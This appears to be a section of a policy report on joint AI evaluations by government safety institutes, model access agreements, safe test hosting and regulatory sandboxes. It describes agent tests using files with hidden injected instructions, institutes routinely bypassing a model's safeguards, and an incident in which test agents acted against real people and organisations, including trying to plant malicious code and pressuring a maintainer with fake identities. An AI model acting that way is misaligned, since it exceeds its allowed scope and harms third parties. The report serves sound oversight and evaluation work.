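*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. One model, which the report does not identify, gave acceptable responses 85.1 percent of the time on average, and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model resisted only about half of the attempts. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

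The automated grader's ratings differed from people's most often in Japanese (18.9 percent of responses), followed by Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In the other four languages, including English, they differed on no more than 5 percent. If one institute had worked in English and another in Japanese, and both had relied on the grader alone, they could have reported a difference between languages that came partly from the grader.

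The summary presented in Paris linked the grader's errors to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures don't fit that explanation well. The grader did worst in Japanese, for which developers have plenty of text, while Kiswahili, which has far less, was among its four best languages.

In most disagreements between the grader and the human annotator, the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what condition the hair needed to be in. The grader accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning. The human annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

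Human checks have problems too. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and that most languages had few reviewers. Annotators may also live under different laws. The Canadian team graded Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. An annotator in a country that still protected the poem could reasonably have failed a response that the Canadians passed.

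The published scores also come from a single run per language, so they contain an unknown amount of chance variation. The teams had compared three runs in English and two in Japanese and considered them consistent enough. Vij and colleagues still recommend several runs in every language next time, and clearer rules for borderline cases. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) recommends more detailed grading rules, fixed before the test begins.

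In the cybersecurity strand, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each, for a total of 800 attempts. A French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, also with ten attempts each, added 130,000. The published summary gives no success rates for either. According to the summary, the members agreed on prompts and software at the start this time, and the review afterwards went faster than in November.

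### July 2025: agents

The third exercise accompanied a Network meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call it the Network's largest so far and list nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

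The United States is the only Network member missing from the list, and Seah and colleagues do not explain why. Japan AISI mentions ten countries, which doesn't match the list. The United States contributed indirectly, through software its institute had written for the Cybench challenges and the testers used. In the second exercise, it had given input on the analysis of the cybersecurity tests.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents: a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Two other models acted as graders. The testers gave each agent 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, or that involved a file or web page containing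 a hidden instruction. The tools were simulated, so no money moved if an agent followed an instruction to send it to a criminal.

Model A passed about 46 percent of tasks on average across the languages, and Model B about 23 percent. What counted as a pass depended on the task. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but failed a harmless one by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. About 30 percent of harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. A single pass rate therefore doesn't distinguish agents that comply with malicious requests from those that can't use the tools properly.

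Canada's team found that both agents handled some tasks with hidden instructions more safely in Farsi than in English, but this result can be misleading. The team attributed it to the agents being worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi and often failing halfway through a harmful action. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

The sample was also small. For a model that passes 46 percent of 156 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 38 to 54 percent, which is wider than most of the differences between languages. Model A's pass rate in English, part of the shared baseline, is 57.1 percent in the Canadian analysis but 60 percent in the French one. The teams should have worked from one agreed table of results.

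Automated graders did worse on agents than they had on conversations, though the tests differed too much for an exact comparison. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that one grader disagreed with human annotators on about 23 percent of tasks and the other on about 28 percent. In most languages, the graders were too lenient. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders classified the request as harmless. They also tended to pass agents that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, whereas human annotators counted this as partly carrying out the task.

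France's team noticed that the instructions required the grader to work out which kind of task it had been given, which the organisers already knew. The team wrote a simpler version without that question. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting results for each kind of task separately and writing separate grading instructions for each.

The British institute led the other strand, on cybersecurity. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on the 40 Cybench challenges and on 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5 percent of the Intercode tasks and 10.5 percent of the Cybench ones, while Model F solved 56.5 and 8.2 percent. The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than anything else the teams varied, including the model.

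The scoring rule can matter nearly as much. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on only some of its ten attempts. One institute might report the average success rate, and another might count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.3 and ten attempts, the first institute would report about 30 percent for that task, while the second would have a 97 percent chance of counting it as solved.

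Faults in the test environment also lowered some scores. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. In another task, the agents needed a file from the internet that their virtual machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but a government that relied on the raw scores could have judged the models less capable than they were.

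### How one setting lowered an agent's score

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next token. The model gives each possible token i a raw score zᵢ, and software turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature. A low one concentrates the probability on the best-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out.

In a hypothetical example, an agent must choose between a useful command and a useless one, and the useful command's raw score is higher by 2. The agent picks the useless command 2.6 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.55 and 15 percent of the time at 1.15. Over 20 such choices, the higher temperature reduces its chance of making no mistake from 59 percent to 4 percent. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the effect on them should be smaller, but long tasks have many steps at which a random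 choice can cause harm.

In the July 2025 exercise, the testers tried temperatures of 0.55, 0.7, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15, with ten attempts at each task. On Intercode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score by about 39 percent. If one institute had measured a 65 percent success rate at 0.55, another testing the same model on the same tasks at 1.15 would have measured about 40 percent. Model E also issued about 140 percent more distinct commands at 1.15, so it was trying more approaches.

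Model F's score barely moved. Seah and colleagues suggest this was because two other settings had removed the least likely tokens before the model chose one. One setting kept only the 64 most likely tokens, and the other kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability. Model E had no such limits. Two institutes could therefore agree on a temperature and still get different results if they did not also agree on the other two settings.

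The published findings are inconsistent about which model was sensitive to temperature. The statistical analysis shows that it was Model E, but the list of key findings and the shorter summary on the British institute's website both name Model F. The models are anonymous, so outside readers cannot rerun them to check which is right. It is also unclear at what temperature performance began to decline, because another passage reports that Model E performed best at around 0.85 and 1.0.

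Temperature does not always affect results. South Korea's team varied it from 0 to 1 in the fraud and leaks strand and found no significant effect on Model A. Seah and colleagues recommend a quick trial of several settings on a few representative tasks before the full test. Two institutes that want comparable scores would also benefit from both running one agreed set of values, in addition to any others they try.

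Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Model E had used up its allowance in 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. Going from five attempts per task to ten also did little to reduce the uncertainty. A pilot with a small budget could have saved half its computing costs on each of these choices, although a more capable model might have made better use of the extra tokens.

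### From the exercises to shared guidance

Seven months after the third exercise, the members published a list of eight points on which they agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out:

- Evaluators should set a clear objective before testing.
- They should make their methods transparent and, in principle, repeatable.
- The amount of elicitation should suit the purpose of the test.
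- Even a small project needs quality checks, such as reading transcripts.
- Reports should describe each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should carry uncertainty estimates and reflect realistic use.
- Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open: whether tests should start from a theory of how harm would happen, what to prioritise, what to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems. France's institute addressed what to prioritise, Canada's what to share, and Singapore's how to test whole systems. Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments, measures of how an agent reached its result, and a mix of rule-based, automated and human grading. The EU's AI Office contributed a post on the opportunities and risks that a test should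 address.

The best-practice guidance followed in July 2026. It covers automated tests of models but leaves out tests of agents, which were the subject of the third exercise, and tests of safeguards, which took up much of the second. Its scope is closest to that of the small exercise of November 2024, though many of its practices also apply to agents.

The exercises may not have produced this agreement. They came first and many of the lessons match, but the guidance cites another possible source for each matching lesson.

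| Advice in the July 2026 guidance | Exercise with a matching lesson | Other source that the guidance cites |
|---|---|---|
| Score outputs in the same way, and vary prompts according to the aim | November 2024 | Draft guidelines from NIST |
| Record temperature and related settings | November 2024 and July 2025 | NIST's draft and a British post on elicitation |
| Check automated graders against people | February and July 2025 | Singapore's starter kit for testing applications |
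| Make a small trial run first | July 2025 | Singapore's starter kit |
| Read transcripts for signs of faults and cheating | July 2025 | A joint British and American paper on analysing logs |

The main text of the guidance doesn't name the three exercises, though it says it draws on members' work. UK AISI's account of the consensus credits workshops in San Diego in December 2025 and members' continuing work. NIST claims that the consensus reflects many of the American institute's efforts, including its draft guidelines. NIST has an interest in taking credit, but the claim is plausible because the guidance refers to the draft so often. The United States is very unlikely to have based that draft on an exercise it did not join, although it might have read the results.

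The point about languages is the most likely to have come from the exercises, because two of the three focused on it. But the July 2026 guidance has no section on languages. The exercises probably gave the members shared experience and some good examples, but the members might well have reached a similar agreement without the exercises.

Earlier exercises had a clearer effect on later ones. In February 2025, the members finalized their cybersecurity prompts in advance because of the trouble in November. For the third exercise, they added a second grading model and, after feedback from the previous round, hid the automated grades from the human annotators. These changes in how governments work together reach the second step of the outcome scale (a common method) and the third (an exchange of results).

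### What governments did with the results

There is no public record of any government changing a decision because of the three exercises, for example by delaying a purchase or asking a developer for stronger safeguards. The organisers had not designed the exercises for that purpose. They mostly chose models that anyone could already download, and in the second and third exercises they hid which model had which score. In Paris they stated that the results did not show whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. This approach was sensible for a first attempt at a common method, but it also meant that no minister was waiting for the results to make a decision.

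Other people have used the work. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, linked to the report on the second exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). That month, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the Network's guidance in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). A ministry refusing a test report because it did not follow the guidance would be better evidence of influence.

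AISI's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul mentions no fourth exercise. A new one could use the methods from the first three and add a decision, which they lacked. In the example of the benefit offices, each ministry would record before the test whether it intended to buy the agent, and again after seeing its partners' results. If a ministry planned to buy but then declined because a partner's testers had got the agent to leak bank details, the exercise would reach the fourth step of the scale.

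The timetable is realistic, since three exercises took place in about ten months. The first took two months with three institutes and public benchmarks. A pilot could repeat that exercise in its first quarter to find differences in software and settings, then spend the rest of the year on the model the governments have to decide about.

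## Getting access to models and testing them safely

Anyone could download most of the models in the Network's exercises. But to find a dangerous ability before the public can use it, a government needs pre-deployment access, meaning permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. In most countries this access depends on the developer's consent, and in 2026 the United States showed that a developer's home government can also withhold access. Testing also carries risks, as several incidents that year showed.

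### What each level of access can show

| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send the same requests as any customer | What an ordinary user can get from the released product |
| Downloadable weights | Run their own copy, retrain it and strip out its safeguards | What anyone with enough computing power could do with that model |
| Pre-release model with safeguards | Attack the safeguards before launch | How hard it would be to misuse the planned product |
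| Pre-release model without safeguards | Measure the model's full ability before launch | What could happen if the safeguards failed |

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, show why safeguards matter to a tester. They are the same underlying model, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Fable, the public version, has safeguards that limit its answers in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted some of them in Mythos, which only selected organisations could use.

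If Fable refuses to look for flaws in a bank's software, a tester can't tell whether the model is unable to find them or its safeguards are stopping it. Giving Mythos the same request would probably show which, but it wouldn't show how easily a criminal could get the same help from Fable. A government worried about a public release therefore needs to test the model both with and without its safeguards.

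### What an access agreement has to settle

The terms below are suggestions for a one-year pilot.

| Issue | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| Timing | Four weeks with a version close to the final one, and notice of any later changes |
| Safeguards | A written list of the filters that are on and off in each test |
| Security | Named testers, a dedicated network, and no training on the test questions |
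| Publication | The fact of the test, its methods and its main findings, within 60 days of release |
| Developer's review | Ten working days to correct errors and request the removal of dangerous details, with no veto over conclusions |
| Third countries | Scores go to named partner institutes, but attack methods only with the developer's consent |
| Accidents | Who can stop a test, who warns the people affected, and who pays |

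A time limit on testing protects developers from open-ended delay, but it can leave a model untested. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for compulsory evaluations by CAISI, the American institute. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse a release. A voluntary pilot can do neither, so a small institute should choose a few tests it can finish on time.

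The agreement also needs to cover the testers' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that letting foreign employees use an export-controlled model may count as an export, and so may sending requests to the model through other software. A joint team from three countries could suddenly lose most of its members if the rules changed.

Governments may not disclose even that a test took place. In January 2026, a member of the British parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such secrecy may help keep developers willing to cooperate, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a pilot achieved anything.

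An institute negotiating alone can easily overlook sharing results with third countries. If its agreement doesn't allow this, a joint exercise can't go beyond agreeing on a method.

Developers will want something in return, such as knowledge that governments have and companies lack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of America's National Nuclear Security Administration, which evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET also recommends legal protection for outside researchers, so that a developer cannot suspend their accounts or sue them for doing useful tests. A government that hires private testers should write this protection into the agreement.

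### The joint tests of late 2024

The American and British institutes ran the first joint pre-deployment test on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests covering biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

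US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published results four weeks later, on 19 November. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) mention only "a limited period of access", so nobody can use this test to work out how many weeks a pilot needs. They warned that ordinary users, with more time, would probably find ways to get more out of the model and get around its safeguards.

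The two institutes' cybersecurity results differed slightly. The American team found that the new model solved 32.5 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The new model solved 36 percent of those at "apprentice" level, against 29 percent for the best comparison model. These gaps may be due to chance, but a government that saw only the American figures might have concluded that the upgrade had brought no progress.

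US AISI and UK AISI also got past the model's safeguards, the UK team "routinely" and the US team in most cases. They noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other systems. They did not report any change Anthropic made in response.

The second joint test covered an early version of OpenAI's o1, which the company released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again shared their findings with the developer before release, but this time they did not test safeguards. That version lacked some of the protections planned for the public one, and it often had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, ran the full set of tests, fixed some of the remaining faults and ran everything again. An agreement that allowed time for only one run could have made o1 look less capable than it was.

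In the American tests, o1 solved 45 percent of the 40 challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. Specialists from the US cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency read the transcripts, which helped the evidence reach people who could act on it. In the British apprentice-level tests, o1 tied with the best comparison model at 46 percent.

That British figure is hard to reconcile with November's. The comparison group for o1 included the upgraded Claude, which had led at that level in November with just 36 percent. The institute may have allowed more attempts, redesigned its agent or tested a different selection of models. Even scores from the same institute a month apart need checking before anyone treats them as a trend.

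The two tests reached the third step of the coordination scale, because the institutes interpreted their findings together and gave developers material they could use. There is no public evidence that a government changed a decision. The institutes stated in both technical reports that the results did not show whether a model was safe or fit for release.

### How access became a diplomatic matter in 2026

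On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government ordered the company to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The order came from the Commerce Department, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press called the order Washington's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models, in a story Broadband Breakfast carried as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Earlier export controls had focused on chips and other hardware, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

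Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details. The company, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, believed the government was worried about a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

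Testing before the release did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic had worked with the American government, AISI and others, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. But the company and the government apparently had not agreed on how severe a weakness must be to justify withdrawing a model. An access agreement should therefore record what each side will do if testers, or anyone else, find a weakness of a given severity.

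The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos in late June and relaxed the controls on 30 June. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. The company also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how severe such weaknesses are.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed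 the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

AISI had already missed one model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the exclusion to the White House request. That is plausible, but Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

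The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan, by then AI minister, announced the next day that Britain would keep its early access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

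The British institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded of its kind. A smaller country would probably have less influence in Washington. Its pilot should seek the consent of both the developer and the developer's government, and have a backup plan in case either withdraws.

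### How a test can cause an incident

To measure the most a model could do in an attacker's hands, testers give it a hard goal, powerful tools and sometimes an internet connection, and they switch off some of its safeguards. This makes the test more realistic, but also more dangerous if the agent strays from its task. The break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's breaches of three real organisations both happened during evaluations.

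AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks used for hacking tests. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances.

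AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Some tasks were misconfigured, so that going beyond the task's limits appeared necessary to an agent, though it was not.

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has argued that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The open internet access and faulty tasks support his argument, but AISI found that some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also could not tell to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real.

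By these figures, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent) went wrong. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun about three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

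### What a test host should have to do

The test host is the institute whose computers run the agents. The first four duties below follow from changes AISI is making, and the others are additions suited to a joint pilot.

- **Internet access:** Keep it off unless someone justifies it in writing for that test, and then allow only the connections the task needs.
- **Live monitoring:** Watch each run as it happens, with the power to block an action or stop the run.
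- **Task checks:** Confirm before the test that an agent can solve every task by the intended route.
- **Limits that don't rely on the model:** Assume that a capable agent may exceed its instructions, and restrict in advance what it could reach.
- **Separate runs:** Prevent agents from finding anything that earlier ones left behind.
- **New approval for each model:** Repeat the risk assessment whenever a more capable model arrives. AISI acknowledged that it had not revisited its judgement on internet access quickly enough.
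- **A stopping drill:** Time how long staff take to halt every run, including at night.
- **Reporting:** Treat the host like a developer under the national incident-reporting pilot, and use the incident channel if an agent reaches a system abroad.

The host should also tell agents explicitly not to contact real people or outside systems. AISI had not done so because it saw no clear need to with models trained to behave well. Such an instruction is easy to add but can't replace a technical limit.

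Complete isolation would be safer still. The scientists who signed October's open letter wanted advanced models kept off external networks at first. But an agent without its usual tools may seem less capable than it is, as happened in the Network's third exercise when a needed file was out of reach. For most first pilots, the host could copy the necessary files into a closed network and accept a slightly less realistic test. A partner that cannot meet these conditions should analyse results and let someone else run the agents.

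### What a country can do if it is refused

A country without early access can still test models with downloadable weights. This testing would give a new institute practice and useful evidence about systems that criminals can also download, but it would not show what an unreleased closed model can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers some open-source models, to track how capabilities spread.

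Officials can also prepare their tests in advance and run them through the public interface on the day a model comes out. They would get no warning before the release but could still advise hospitals or banks within days. This doesn't work for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected American organisations.

A country may get information earlier by working through a partner. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with Australia's institute to collaborate on good evaluation practice and share research findings. A country in Australia's position could ask its partner to add a few questions to a pre-release test, such as whether the model will help with fraud in the country's language. It would need to check that the partner's access agreement allows the partner to share the answers abroad, and accept that the developer might see the questions.

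Britain's experience suggests that negotiation is worth trying. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, which came 17 days after the first report of the American request. Requiring developers to give access before they sell a model in the country would be stronger, but it would usually need a new law, and a developer might stay out of a small market. Britain also wants to gain influence by developing more of its own technology, but that will take far longer than a year.

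Governments can do some preparation without access to unreleased models. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in official systems, according to NDTV Profit, and staff have been working to fix them faster. Even if a ministry cannot find out what the next model will do, it can count its known but unfixed weaknesses each month and aim to fix the worst before that model arrives.

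## Running regulatory sandboxes at home and across borders

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm and a regulator find out together how a product behaves once a hospital or bank uses it, and which of the regulator's rules fit it badly. Regulators need this information as well as the results of tests before release, which measure what a model can do. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), sandboxes first appeared in British financial regulation in 2016, and governments have since tried them in transport, energy, telecommunications and health.

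### Relaxing rules, giving advice or arranging tests

Some sandboxes relax the law for participating firms. In Vietnam, a certificate sets the scope, area and duration of a test, the reporting duties, the grounds for suspension and any exemptions from legal requirements, according to Việt Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox*. Firms can also get limited relief from liability. Dubai opened a looser scheme in October 2026. Companies need at least a basic working product to apply, and WAM's *Dubai Future Foundation launches AI Sandbox* (2026) reports that they may seek exemptions, subject to approval by the relevant authorities.

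Britain proposed a sandbox of this kind, the AI Growth Lab, in October 2025. It would let ministers or regulators temporarily change specific rules for firms testing AI products, in areas such as healthcare and transport. The government ruled out changes to some protections, including safety and workers' rights. The Lab would need new legislation, so a ministry that copied the idea from scratch could easily spend its pilot year getting a law passed.

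Other sandboxes only give advice. Norway's data protection authority has helped firms apply privacy law to AI projects since 2020. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock for medical devices that use AI. It chose five technologies for its first round in December 2024 and seven for a second. One of the first five was a Philips system that drafts the conclusion of a radiology report. Such a system raises the question of how a manufacturer can show that its software doesn't invent findings. The Airlock doesn't approve devices or excuse them from the rules. In a separate scheme in London, up to ten manufacturers will put devices into live clinical use under supervision, according to the MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched*.

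Assurance trials pair an organisation that uses AI with a specialist testing firm, and do not need a regulator to supervise them. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, 16 testing firms worked with 17 organisations to test the generative AI applications those organisations had built. That May, the organisers reported that few participants had suitable test data to hand, and that checking only an application's final output could miss faults in earlier steps.

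| Trial | Relief from rules | Size or timing |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's controlled testing | Yes, as each certificate specifies | Detailed rules in force since May 2026 |
| Dubai's AI Sandbox | Possible, with official approval | Applications close on 18 December 2026 |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Yes, except for listed protections | Needs legislation |
| EU sandboxes | Protection from fines, and an exception for reusing some personal data | At least one covering each member state by August 2027 |
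| UK AI Airlock | None | 5 technologies, then 7 |
| Singapore's assurance pilot | None | 17 organisations and 16 testing firms |

Of these trials, Singapore's has the clearest link to something other governments use. Its lessons helped shape the starter kit for testing applications, which the institutes' Network cited in its July 2026 guidance. But participation was voluntary, and no regulator had promised to base any decision on the results.

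A sandbox that relaxes rules attracts firms only if those rules stand in their way. Most countries have few binding duties on frontier AI, so the obstacles are more likely to be older rules on medical devices, banking or privacy. A regulator can identify them by asking five or six firms which legal provision stops them from testing. If the firms can't name one, an advisory sandbox or an assurance trial will be quicker to set up and probably just as useful.

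### From the call for applicants to the exit report

Suppose a health regulator wants to know whether hospitals can let an AI agent reschedule appointments. The main danger is that the agent delays a patient who needs urgent care. By the end of the year, the regulator has to decide whether staff must approve every change.

The call for applicants should state that question. Otherwise the regulator may receive many proposals unrelated to its decision. Perset and colleagues note that firms often struggle to understand eligibility and selection criteria, and that regulators may lack the technical expertise to judge applications.

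The European Commission's new rules for AI sandboxes, which took their final form on 10 November 2026, offer a good list of criteria for selecting projects. The site Europalov reproduces their preamble in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026). Regulators should consider the legal difficulty a project raises, how much they would learn from it, its public benefit, its maturity and its novelty. They may also turn firms away for lack of capacity, and a rejected firm can appeal.

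In the hospital trial, the regulator should value what it can learn over how novel an agent is. It would learn more from two ordinary agents in two very different hospitals than from one brilliant agent in a hospital with excellent staff. Marcelin describes a proposal by Novelli and colleagues to put firms on separate tracks because a firm with an early prototype needs different help from one nearly ready to sell.

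The regulator and the firm then agree on a sandbox plan, which describes the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. A useful plan for the hospitals would fit on a few pages:

- **Question:** How often does the agent move an urgent appointment without good reason?
- **Comparison:** Staff reschedule a similar set of appointments without the agent.
- **Permissions:** The agent can read the calendar and propose changes, but staff approve each one for the first two months.
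- **Relief:** The regulator lists any rule it is suspending, for whom and until when. If it is only giving advice, the plan says so.
- **Safeguards:** Patients know about the trial and can ask for a human to handle their appointment.
- **Stopping conditions:** The trial pauses if the agent delays an urgent patient by more than a day, if it reaches records outside the calendar, or if staff cannot switch it off within ten minutes.

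Regulators should set the stopping conditions before the trial, when nobody has a result to defend. Under the amended EU AI Act, an authority can suspend a test temporarily or permanently if no effective mitigation is possible, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The text gives no numerical limits, so each trial plan has to include them.

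Firms need more explanation of liability than of anything else in the plan. In the EU, a company in a sandbox stays liable for damage to other people, so a patient can still sue if the agent makes them miss cancer treatment. But authorities will not fine the company for breaching the AI Act if it follows the plan and follows the official guidance in good faith. The same protection applies under other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the test and gave guidance. A company handling patient records therefore has good reason to want the data protection authority involved from the start.

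At the end, the firm can ask for written proof of what it completed, and the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. Inspectors and certification bodies must take both into account when they assess the product later, which should save time. Neither document is an approval, and in Vietnam, too, a firm that finishes a test gains no automatic right to deploy. The sandbox's terms should forbid firms from advertising their participation as an endorsement, because customers may not know that it isn't one.

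EU authorities can publish an exit report only if the firm agrees. Firms have a reason to refuse when the results are bad, but other hospitals need those results most. A pilot can avoid this by requiring firms to agree before entry that a short summary will be published. The firm could remove trade secrets from the summary, but not the number of urgent patients whose appointments the agent moved.

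Perset and colleagues say a typical sandbox lasts around six months, and the EU gives authorities up to three months to answer an application. Together, these would leave a one-year pilot only three months for writing the call, agreeing on plans and reporting. The regulator should therefore draft the forms and a model plan before the year begins, and aim to answer applicants within six weeks.

### The EU's deadline and Spain's head start

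The AI Act requires each EU country to set up at least one AI sandbox or join another country's. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* confirms.

Few countries would have been ready for the first date. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, which found that one country had a working sandbox, five were setting one up, four had announced plans and sixteen had not communicated any. These figures cover 26 of the 27 members. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies difficulties with capacity, coordination and making sandboxes attractive to firms.

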